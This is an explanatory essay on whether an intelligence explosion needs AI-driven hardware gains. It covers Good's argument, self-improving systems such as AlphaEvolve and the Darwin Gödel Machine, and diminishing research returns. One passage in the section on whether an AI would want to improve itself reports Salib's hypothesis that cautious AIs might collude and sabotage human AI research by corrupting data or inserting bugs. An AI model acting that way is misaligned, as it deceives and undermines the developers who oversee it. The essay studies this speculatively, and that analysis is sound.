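# Does an intelligence explosion require AI to improve its own hardware?

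## What is an intelligence explosion, and what counts as better hardware?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in artificial intelligence (AI) capability. It would begin when AI systems became good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which would then build better ones still. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea around 1960, and for decades it mostly interested philosophers and science-fiction writers, but it is now a practical matter for the companies that build AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, and that by August they completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1%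 in March.

An intelligence explosion might be possible on existing chips through better software alone, or it might need better machines or more of them. If software is enough, it could take place inside one company's data centres; otherwise its speed would depend on factories, power supplies and investors. The answer depends a good deal on what "explosion", "hardware" and "require" mean, and writers use all three words in more than one way.

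### Good's argument

An early version appears in a report of 1959. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, held that once people have a good enough machine they can put it to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" will then occur. The famous version came six years later, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its steps are these:

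1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would "then unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step is fairly solid. People built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better than people at building machines, so it ought to be able to build one better than itself. The problem is the move from the third step to the fourth. An intelligence explosion has to be fast, and the ability to design a better machine tells us little about how long the work takes or what resources it needs. The argument needs a further premise, which Good never states: each machine can design a better one with the research time, experiments,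 chips, electricity and money available to it, and this stays true generation after generation.

Whether progress speeds up depends on how much more work each new design takes than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that each machine is twice as good at design work as its predecessor, and that the first takes 12 months to design its successor. If each new design takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the second machine finishes its design in 9 months and the third in under 7, so progress speeds up. If each new design takes three times as much work, the second machine needs 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though each machine is better than the one before.

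Good did think about cost, but only about the cost of the first machine. A machine with ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, he wrote, since there are cheaper ways of making people, but "at double the cost" it could probably reach ultraintelligence. He gave no price for the second machine, or the tenth. A slightly earlier essay comes closer. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to educate a machine of genius level, teach it "its own construction" and then ask it for "a far more economical and larger machine". The word "economical" fills the gap if the machine can deliver, but asking for a cheaper successor is no evidence that one is available. (The teaching step has since grown into an objection of its own, that an AI ignorant of its own workings could not improve them.)

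Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's word "unquestionably". In their models, an explosion may not follow because ideas become harder to find or because the process runs short of something that intelligence can't replace. Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century was wrong, but that has no bearing on what such a machine would do next.

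The idea of an intelligence explosion included better hardware from the beginning. Good worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and answered that it could instead improve itself "by becoming larger", in the 1962 essay, or "by acquiring new equipment", in 1965. He didn't discuss in either text whether a machine could improve as much with the equipment it already had.

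### How fast is an explosion?

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use a much stricter definition, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Faster-than-exponential growth falls between the two, with each doubling taking less time than the last rather than the same time, as in exponential growth.

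Cunningham and colleagues call such growth self-sustaining acceleration when AI systems can produce it without any increase in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training hardware. To test for it, they consider a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms and count every way this helps further research. If the flow of new improvements rises by more than 1%, the growth rate climbs. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth stays exponential, and if it rises by less, the growth rate falls toward zero.

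A few made-up sequences of doubling times show how much the definitions differ. In the table, "years into months" means that progress has become at least ten times faster, so a year's worth takes about five weeks or less.

| Months per doubling | Years into months? | Faster than exponential? | Infinite in finite time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 … | No | No | No |
| 12, then 1, 1, 1 … | Yes, after a year | Only at the jump | No |
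| 12, 6, 4, 3 … | Yes, within three years | Yes | No |
| 12, 9, 6.75, 5.06 … | Yes, after about three and a half years | Yes | Yes, at four years |
| 12, 11.88, 11.76, 11.64 … | Only after 90 years | Yes | Yes, at 100 years |

The fourth row is the example in which each new machine design takes one and a half times as much work as the last. Each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before, and the doubling times add up to 48 months, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The last row has the same mathematical form, but nobody living through its first few decades would notice anything explosive. In the second row, the world changes enormously within a couple of years, even though capabilities never head towards infinity.

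Nothing real becomes infinite. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that physical hardware can operate only so fast. The strict definition therefore makes more sense as a description of a model's equations, which hold only for a while. Taken literally, it would rule out an intelligence explosion even with better hardware, because no finite stock of chips can do infinite work. The looser definition is imprecise, and Chan and colleagues concede that making it precise is tricky and a job for future work. But it describes something that could happen, so "intelligence explosion" has that meaning below except where a source uses a stricter one.

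### Software, and three kinds of better hardware

For Chan and colleagues, a hardware advance is anything that raises the quality or quantity of the computing hardware on which developers build and run AI. Software advances improve the data, algorithms, code and working processes. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes a similar distinction. It counts as software every improvement that doesn't come from computing power, including better training methods, training data that AI systems generate, and adjustments to a model after its main training. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by software improvements alone, with the stock of hardware fixed.

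Software gains can be very large. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between its release in 2019 and 2026. Algorithmic efficiency doubles whenever the computing power needed for a given level of capability halves, so this gain amounts to about nine and a half doublings.

Some improvements are close to the border between hardware and software. For example, a kernel is a low-level program that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip, and a better kernel can make the same chip do more useful work per second. This counts as a software improvement because the chip itself hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues note that a kernel already running at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.

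"Better hardware" can mean several things that an AI, or its owners, might pursue. One is designing better chips, so that the same factories produce chips that perform more calculations per second. AI could in principle do all the thinking this research requires, but a new design has no effect until a factory adopts it and produces the chips in quantity.

Another is to get more chips of the same kind. For the world as a whole, this means manufacturing more chips and eventually building new factories, which takes years. A single company can move faster by buying or renting chips that others would have used, but it can't do this forever because it doesn't add to the world's total.

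Moving an AI onto faster machines that already exist doesn't require anyone to invent or build hardware. If a research system's owners transfer it from old chips to an existing cluster that is twice as fast, it finishes its work in half the time, though its ideas are no better than before. A second gain has to wait until somebody makes a still faster machine. Good had a very large gain of this type in mind in 1962, when he suspected that his cost estimate was too high because electronic components would run about a million times as fast as a neuron.

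All of these look alike in an equation, since each might double the computing power available. They differ in what has to happen first, and only chip design is a case of AI improving its own hardware in the plain sense. A company that earns more because its AI is better, and spends the money on more of the same chips, has created a feedback loop between AI and hardware even though no AI designed the chips. Cunningham and colleagues say this effect is already self-evident at individual firms, and they cite an estimate that the number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Hardware is therefore not about to stop growing, and holding it fixed is a way to find out how much software could do alone.

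### What the computing power is for

The usual word for computing power is compute, and AI developers need it for three different jobs.

Training compute is the computing power used to make a model. A developer runs thousands of chips on a huge body of data for about three months to produce one new leading model.

Experiment compute is used to test research ideas. A researcher who suspects that a change to the learning procedure will help might train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare them. Most research compute goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and about 90% for experiments, which include all training that didn't feed directly into a public product.

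Inference compute is the computing power used to run a finished model, for instance when it writes code. Running a thousand copies at once takes roughly a thousand times as much as running one.

Chan and colleagues use inference compute to estimate how many automated researchers a company could run today. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text about the length of a short word) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, one working day for a person. Dividing OpenAI's daily output by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a factor of ten either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI with expert-level research ability would need about as much compute to run as present systems do.

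That number suggests that the hardware to run the automated researchers may already exist, so an explosion might not have to wait for new chips. But it covers only inference. Twenty million automated researchers would also need compute to test their ideas, and chips that are running the researchers can't run those tests at the same time.

Software improvements affect the three uses differently as well. If a new technique halves the compute needed to run a model, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If it halves the compute needed to train a model, the developer can train a more capable one with the same compute, but can't run more copies of it. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how many additional researchers such a gain is worth. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can also move them between uses, such as from serving customers to running experiments, so research compute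 can grow on "fixed hardware" until research uses every chip.

### What "require" could mean

The claim that an intelligence explosion requires better hardware may mean that none is possible without it. A single workable route on existing chips would refute the claim in this sense. Chan and colleagues in effect reject it, because they think there is a coherent route through software alone that fits the present evidence, but they do not predict that an explosion will happen that way.

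The claim may instead be that software alone could produce an explosion in principle, but that one probably won't happen in practice without hardware gains. Showing that one software-only route could work does little to settle this version of the claim. The answer depends more on measurements, such as how quickly research gets harder and how well small experiments can substitute for large ones. Chan and colleagues are talking about requirement in this weaker sense when they remark that AI-driven improvements in hardware could make an explosion "all the more likely", and this is consistent with everything they say about software.

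An explosion could also start on existing hardware but soon stop. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows down after about a thousandfold gain in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. Slower explosions follow later, once AI has also automated chip design and perhaps chip production. Forethought equates a thousandfold gain with roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so even an explosion that hardware limits stopped at that point would fit a whole generation of progress into a very short time.

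Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting all of them. They might think a software explosion is possible, even likely, but that it would die out quickly without new chips. The need for better hardware, in any of the three senses, also doesn't mean that an AI has to supply it. Human engineers already design faster chips every year and investors already pay for new factories, so an explosion could depend on hardware growth at every stage while the AI systems themselves worked only on software.

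## Must an AI understand itself to improve itself?

In 1962, Good planned to teach a machine how it was built before asking it to design a better one. Some later writers have treated this step as necessary, because an AI that doesn't understand its own design, in their view, can't improve it and so can't start an intelligence explosion. If they are right, hardware becomes especially important, because a faster chip speeds up an AI's thinking whether or not the AI understands its own software.

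The argument runs like this:

1. An AI can set off an intelligence explosion only by improving its own design, or its successors' designs, again and again.
2. Nobody, human or machine, can improve a design without understanding it.
3. An AI may be unable to understand its own design.
4. So an AI may be unable to set off an intelligence explosion, however capable it is in other ways.

The AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), who consider an explosion very likely, accept something close to the second premise. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, they write that the "one absolute prerequisite" is for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to become smart enough to understand its own design. They reject the third premise more or less by definition. They define an AGI as having every form of intelligence that humans have. At least some humans will understand how to design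 AGIs by the time one exists, so an AGI will be able to understand this too.

Loosemore and Goertzel allow an exception. A system just clever enough to do general household chores might be an AGI in a minimal sense and still be useless for AI research. If all AGIs were like that, the speed of human thinking would still limit research and there would be no explosion. In their view, the explosion begins when an AGI qualified to do AI research starts doing it.

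A definition can't show that anyone will ever build such a system, and this one isn't meant to. But it doesn't distinguish between understanding how a system was built and understanding how it works. The people who "understand AGI design" may have only the first kind of understanding, and it isn't obvious which kind an AI would need to improve itself.

### Doubts about self-understanding

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Alexander Kruel asks whether intelligence can work on itself at all. He asks how anyone knows that an intelligence of a given level can handle its own complexity efficiently, and points out that many humans can't even handle the complexity of a worm's brain.

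People struggle to understand the brains of worms, rabbits and chimpanzees too, so their trouble understanding the human brain needn't come from a special barrier to self-understanding. Evolution put brains together without a plan, and living tissue is hard to probe, which is enough to explain why neuroscience is difficult. The understanding also doesn't have to fit inside one mind. A team of engineers can design a machine that no single member understands completely, and an AI could likewise set many copies of itself to study different parts of its design.

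Hall (2007) recounts in *Self-improving AI* that researchers had spent half a century trying to write programs that could learn and improve themselves, and that every one stalled at a disappointingly low level. The programs that came closest, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, appeared to work well at first but then stopped making progress. Many in the field came to regard the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as a mistake, which they called the "bootstrap fallacy". Chimpanzees seem to support this view, since they can learn but will never create even a chimp-level AI.

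Hall asks whether there is a threshold, which he calls universality, above which a learner can improve itself without limit. Humans might be below it. In that case, they might be able to build a machine equal to themselves, and that machine might be able to build its own equal, but neither could build anything more capable than itself.

Hall is most persuaded by the argument that humans have already passed the threshold as a group. An individual scientist has a limited memory, a limited lifespan and a tendency to get stuck in familiar ideas, but science as a whole has no evident ceiling and has repeatedly replaced the intuitions that people are born with. Anyone who can build one human-level machine can build a community of them. This is a good answer to Kruel, since it makes self-understanding a job for a research community. It also led Hall to expect a slower takeoff than some people feared,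 because there would first have to be many AIs at the level of research scientists.

Hall also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That now looks almost backwards, since AI systems write most of the code at one leading company. AI progress therefore seems less likely to stop at a household factotum that can't do technical work than it did in 2007 or 2011.

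### What would an AI have to know?

Understanding a design can mean at least three things, and the argument looks different for each.

An AI could understand itself in the sense of knowing its internal workings, meaning which calculations inside it lead to one answer rather than another. Human researchers have only patchy knowledge of this kind about the systems they build. They have still made great progress, including cutting the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700, without having to work out what each of GPT-2's parameters does. If "understanding" means knowing the internal workings, the second premise is false.

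An AI might instead know the method that produced it: the structure of the network, the training data, and the code that ran the training. A researcher probably needs this knowledge, since someone who has no idea how a system was made won't know what to change. But it is ordinary technical knowledge, and most of it is in files that an AI could read. A company that wanted its AI to work on the next model would have good reason to provide those files. So for this kind of self-knowledge, the second premise is plausible but the third isn't.

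Finally, an AI might know what a change will do before making it. Human researchers can predict this to some extent from theories and hunches, but they run experiments because their hunches are often wrong. Good foresight saves a lot of experiments, but a researcher with poor foresight can still make progress by trying changes and seeing what happens.

The argument works only if one meaning of "understand" makes both premises true, and none of these meanings seems to. Its weakest point is the claim that improvement must begin with understanding.

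### Would an AI come with a manual?

An older reply to the argument is that understanding does matter, but an AI would have plenty of it. People find their brains mysterious because nobody documented them. An AI might consist of separate modules, each with source code, comments and a specification. Even a black-box module could have a label describing what it did and what the other modules assumed about it. Such an AI could double its memory store, or move its software to chips that run twice as fast, then start a new copy and check that nothing had gone wrong.

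This was a reasonable picture of software that people write line by line, but it fits neural networks badly. A modern AI system consists mainly of billions of numbers, which a training process adjusts automatically, and nobody writes comments explaining what they do. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, describes the code for a network's goals as "spread chaotically across billions of parameters". An AI that read its own training code would find out how its developers had made it, but very little about what it had learned from training.

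Part of the old reply still holds. A developer can copy a network exactly, look up any number in it, change that number and later restore the original, none of which a neuroscientist can do with a brain. An AI agent also usually includes ordinary software, often called scaffolding, that gives the trained model instructions, tools and a record of what it has done. This code is as readable as any other. A present-day AI could therefore learn how its scaffolding works by reading the code, but it has almost no comparable explanation of the network itself.

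### Improving what nobody understands

The stronger reply is that an AI can improve itself without understanding how it works. It can change something, measure the result, and keep the change if the system is better. Farmers improved their animals this way for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

Evolution is the extreme case of improvement without self-understanding. Hall observes that evolution faces the same problem as AM did: it searches, builds a structure, and then has an even larger space to search. It ought to have stalled at single-celled life, yet it went on to produce brains without understanding anything. Kruel unintentionally supports this point by claiming that intelligence and evolution both depend on dumb luck for real novelty. If so, much depends on how many things a researcher can try, and a lack of self-knowledge is less of a handicap.

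Two systems from 2025 show what this approach looks like when language models propose the changes.

The first is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe as an evolutionary coding agent. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any attempted solution. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt.
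2. Language models from Google's Gemini family propose edits to the code.
3. The scoring program runs the edited version.
4. Promising versions go into the database, where they can inspire later ones.

The language models in this cycle don't need to understand why they produce the edits they do. A bad edit gets a low score, and the cycle continues. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method of the previous 56 years.

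Several of its other results improved the computing systems that Google uses for AI. It found a better way to divide the large matrix multiplications in one of the kernels used for training Gemini, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The automated experiments took days, whereas engineers had spent months on this sort of tuning. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, which would otherwise sit idle.

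AlphaEvolve also made a small contribution to hardware. It removed some unnecessary bits from the design of an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google put the change into a forthcoming chip. However, software tools used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

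In these cases, Gemini helped make its own training cheaper without any knowledge of its internal workings. The gains were small. If each improvement cut training time by 1%, it would take about 69 successive improvements to halve it. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with a better language model, so there is a feedback loop, but they call the gains "moderate" and say the loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months.

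People remain an important part of the process. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve for mathematical research, reports that they spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would steer the system to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve can search without understanding what it is looking for only because people have worked that out.

### A program that edits itself

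The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to self-improvement in the plain sense, because the program modifies itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. A Gödel machine therefore has to establish what a change will do before making it, which is a very strict requirement for self-knowledge. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so they replaced them with tests.

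The system began with one simple coding agent, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with scaffolding that gave it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system chose an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, read the agent's code and a record of a task the agent had failed, and suggested an improvement. The agent then wrote the improvement into its own code. If the new version still ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if its score was lower than its parent's.

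After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems in existing software, up from 20% for the original agent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human programmer might have thought of the improvements, such as a tool for editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and a routine for making several attempts at a task and picking the best.

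Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method missing:

| Version | SWE-bench score after the run | New agents that could still edit code |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 32.5% |

In the first two rows, the final score was 11 percentage points higher when improved agents made the changes than when the original agent made them all, which gives an idea of how much self-improvement contributed. Fewer of the new agents were broken, too, so the improved agents seem to have become better at modifying themselves as well as at the test. But the full run cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for each of the others, and the SWE-bench score comes from a single run. In the third row, the system had no archive to go back to and hardly progressed, because one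 bad change could spoil everything that came after it.

About half of the full system's new agents could no longer edit code properly, so the system was very poor at predicting what its changes would do. Even among the best agent's ancestors, the score dropped twice, after the 4th and 56th rounds, before later versions beat all earlier ones. The system could still improve because it tested each version and kept the old ones.

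The largest limitation is that the language model never changed. All the improvement was in the scaffolding, the readable outer layer, so the experiment doesn't show an AI improving a network that it can't understand. The best evidence that this can be done is still the record of human researchers. Zhang and colleagues would like a later version to rewrite its own training script and produce a new model, but they left this out partly because training takes so much computing power. The system also couldn't change the process for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

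Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the starting agent 19%. On Polyglot, however, the agent that evolved there with OpenAI's o3-mini beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point when it ran on either Claude model, which suggests that some of the improvements were workarounds for a particular model's weaknesses.

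Other systems have fewer restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two: Gödel Agent, which came before the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the newer Hyperagents, which can also modify the procedure for making modifications. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents using an estimate of how productive their whole line of descendants is likely to be, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. These systems let an AI modify more of itself, though the survey's account of them is still mostly about scaffolding.

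### The price of not understanding

An AI can improve itself by trial and error instead of understanding its own design, but testing each change uses computing power. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Suppose an AI understands its design so poorly that only one change in 40 is a real improvement. It would spend about $14,000 on tests for each improvement. An AI with enough self-knowledge to make one change in ten succeed would spend about $3,500. Both can improve, but the first needs four times as much computing power for each improvement.

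An AI that doesn't understand itself can still improve its software, but it will need more experiments, and each experiment on a large model could cost far more than $350. The self-knowledge argument can't settle whether a fixed stock of chips could run them all, because that depends on how much computing power they need.

Trial and error also needs a way to tell better from worse. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it works only where someone can write an automatic scoring program. The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher score on coding tests is also better at improving itself. That is reasonable for an agent that improves itself by coding. It's much less clear what test would measure good judgement about which research project to pursue for the next year, or how long the result would take.

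So the best surviving version of the second premise is that nobody can reliably improve a design without a way to measure improvement. This constraint is real, and it probably makes some kinds of progress much slower than others. But it also applies to human researchers, who have improved AI for decades despite it.

### "Leave the software alone"

Loosemore and Goertzel write that even if the sceptics are right and a self-understanding AI finds its software too complex to improve, it could "leave the software alone and develop faster hardware". A thousandfold increase in clock speed would be enough for a significant explosion, which they define as reaching roughly 100 to 1,000 times the human level.

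Hall calculated that a human-level AI running a thousand times as fast as a person could read a book in one second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall thought that ordinary progress in chips would make this speed possible within ten years of the first human-level AI, without any self-improvement.

For the fallback to work, the AI has to be good at designing chips without understanding its own mind. This is possible in principle, since human engineers design chips without understanding theirs. Loosemore and Goertzel say that an AI moving itself to faster hardware would also have to set up a hardware research laboratory, and that some of the experiments might be slow, such as waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. They expect a clever enough AI to find ways around many of these delays, because companies today complain about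 the cost and shortage of researchers rather than about slow physical processes.

Kruel is most persuasive about the next step, making the chips. Without some radically new manufacturing technology, an AI would have to use existing factories, perhaps by buying shares in chip makers, and it would depend on people and the wider economy for almost everything. It would also have to do all this with the intelligence it already had, since it would become more intelligent only after it got the new hardware. A company that owned the AI could help with money and contracts, but it would still have to wait for the chips.

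The figure of a thousand is also somewhat doubtful. Loosemore and Goertzel get it by comparing electronics with the brain, where signals pass between neurons about once a millisecond. A machine that copied the brain at the brain's own speed could get much faster. But today's AI systems run on electronic chips, so they already have at least some of this advantage, and another factor of a thousand would have to come from better electronics.

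Even then, speed might not be enough. Hall wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off. An AI that couldn't understand its software at normal speed might still not understand it when running a thousand times faster. But it could run far more trials in the same time, so in practice better hardware would probably still help it improve its software.

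The fallback makes better hardware necessary only for an AI that has no way to improve its software. If trial and measurement work, few capable AIs will be in that position. Loosemore and Goertzel expect an AI that understands its software as well as a human does to improve it well beyond what humans have managed, and they treat better hardware as a backup, not a requirement. By the same reasoning, an AI that can't get better chips could work on its software instead.

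### Would an AI want to improve itself?

An AI might be able to improve itself and still decline to do so. Salib argues that a capable, goal-seeking AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable successor as humans have to fear advanced AI: the successor might pursue different goals and have the power to get its way. (Salib uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how such a system would behave, without assuming that it feels anything.)

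Salib argues that an AI could not easily avoid this by giving its successor the same training objective, because AI systems often learn goals that differ from the objective their developers train them on. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which required keys, in an environment where keys were scarce. When they later put it where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

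An AI rewarded in training for making paper clips might come to value bending metal into their shape. If it used the same rewards to train a better successor, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would be an improvement by the standard of the original objective, but a disaster to the first AI. The first AI can copy the training objective but not its own learned goal, because it doesn't know where in its billions of parameters that goal is.

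An AI's ignorance of its own workings may therefore matter after all, because it could remove the AI's motive to improve itself, though not its ability. Salib thinks AIs will probably be able to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to improve themselves before they can guarantee a successor's goals. Most people can grasp the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has worked out how to align a more capable system. Salib therefore predicts that AI will plateau at roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

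An AI that ran the same software on faster chips would not be retrained, so it would be more likely to keep its goals. Salib calls this a "relatively limited and low-risk" kind of self-improvement, but notes that it would take many complex actions in the real world, perhaps including building a semiconductor factory, and that people might notice. Running at very high speed could also change an AI's priorities. Still, an AI that wanted to keep its goals might choose better hardware even if better software were easier to get.

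Salib argues that it doesn't help much for an AI to modify itself instead of creating a rival, because the modified AI might not share the original's goals and would then have no reason to change back.

A stronger reply is that some software improvements leave an AI's goals alone, just as faster chips do. When AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training kernel, it changed how the chip divided up a calculation but not the underlying mathematics. An AI could accept any number of such improvements to the code it runs on without risking a change to its goals. But the gains are limited, because a kernel can't use more than 100% of the chip's capacity.

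Some AIs might not care whether their successors shared their goals. They would improve themselves while the cautious ones stayed as they were. Salib thinks the cautious AIs might cooperate to stop this, since there may be only a few of them at first and they might be able to verify one another's plans by exposing their code. They might even sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. This is possible, but it would be difficult for systems that are supposed to be only about as capable as humans.

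The most serious difficulty is that self-improvement may not be the AI's decision. People started AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine and chose what each system should improve. Salib concedes in a footnote that humans might improve AI using systems with no awareness of their own situation. Salib considers this a serious danger but sets it aside because such systems wouldn't be improving themselves in the relevant sense. For an intelligence explosion, though, it makes little difference whether the AI wants a better successor or does the work its owners assign.

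The plateau has not appeared so far either. AI systems do about a quarter of one leading company's research and development under only high-level supervision. This is weak evidence against Salib's prediction, which was about AIs that have some say in whether AI is improved, because present systems seem to have very little.

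## Can progress accelerate if each advance takes more work?

Automated researchers could improve AI by trial and error, as people do, but they would also face the problem that the easy improvements tend to come first. If each advance takes more work than the last, even a huge workforce of AI researchers might only keep progress at its old pace, or progress might even slow.

Progress can accelerate if the workforce grows faster than the work each advance requires. Much of the debate about intelligence explosions has considered only one of these growth rates.

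### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence comes from an economics paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It treats a technology's growth rate as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, which is the growth each researcher produces. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, then divides the growth rate by that number to get research productivity.

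Bloom and colleagues' most famous example of advances taking more work is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued for decades, but sustaining it came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. They also find a decline in researchers' contributions to growth in every industry, product and group of firms they examine.

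The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses findings like these to argue against an intelligence explosion. On this view, research is like fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest take more work. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar bought only about half as much growth.

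Thorstad grants that AI systems doing research might cope well with a large body of existing knowledge, which slows human researchers down. But most of the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the researcher, because once the easier discoveries have been made, the remaining ones are harder for anyone to make. Even a small fall in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad doesn't think this prevents a modest advance beyond present knowledge, but he argues against the idea that AI could keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude.

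Thorstad seems right that the difficulty is inherent in the problem, but the workforce can compound too. If doubling software quality eventually takes a thousand times as much work, but the workforce has also grown a thousandfold, progress continues at the same pace.

Moore's law is less discouraging than it looks for the same reason. Thorstad dates the 18-fold increase in researchers to 1971–2014, when chip density would have doubled 21 or 22 times. The number of researchers doubled only slightly more than four times, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of chip density. If better chips had brought a proportional increase in chip researchers, progress would have accelerated enormously. That didn't happen because people did the research, and improving chips doesn't produce more people.

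*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that better chips run chip-design software faster, yet this feedback loop has never run out of control. But the software did only part of the work of designing chips. The essay also proposes that if AI progress continues only because research spending grows exponentially, this counts against a takeoff. By that test, Moore's law would have counted against a takeoff even though each doubling of research effort produced five doublings of chip density. If ideas get even slightly harder to find, steady exponential progress requires ever more effort, so the useful question is how much more effort it requires.

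A better example in the essay is a factory that spends $5 million on a more efficient process and saves $300,000 a year. The factory needs over 16 years to recover the money, so the feedback loop is too weak for the savings to pay for an accelerating research programme.

### Does exponential effort buy only linear progress?

In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) makes the more radical claim that exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress in science. The number of scientists grew about tenfold in 50 years during the twentieth century, and computers became about a million times faster after 1960. Yet Chollet judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. By the same reasoning, a self-improving AI would stagnate unless somebody kept giving it exponentially more computing power.

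Chollet supports this with a toy model. Each of 100 possible discoveries has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers take turns, each using 100 points of effort on the remaining discoveries that add up to the greatest impact. Over 100 runs, the first researcher's total impact averages 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline and builds it into a second model, in which an AI's discoveries speed up its research but each is worth less than the last by a constant factor. The AI's total knowledge levels off, and its rate of progress falls towards zero.

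However, those three scores don't look like an exponential decline, in which each score would be the same percentage of the one before. The second is 39% of the first, and the third is 79% of the second. The scores are much closer to what we'd get if total impact grew with the square root of total effort. That rule would give running totals of 801, 1,133 and 1,387, and the actual totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357. Under this rule, exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress at half the rate, at least until the pool of discoveries begins to run out. Half a doubling of progress for each doubling of effort would still be too little for an AI to accelerate itself. But Chollet used random values because he had no data on real discoveries, so we can't tell from his toy model whether real AI research follows this pattern.

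The finite pool also means the AI will eventually stagnate. Chollet accepts that progress could look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. In that case, the model is compatible with an intelligence explosion that later stops.

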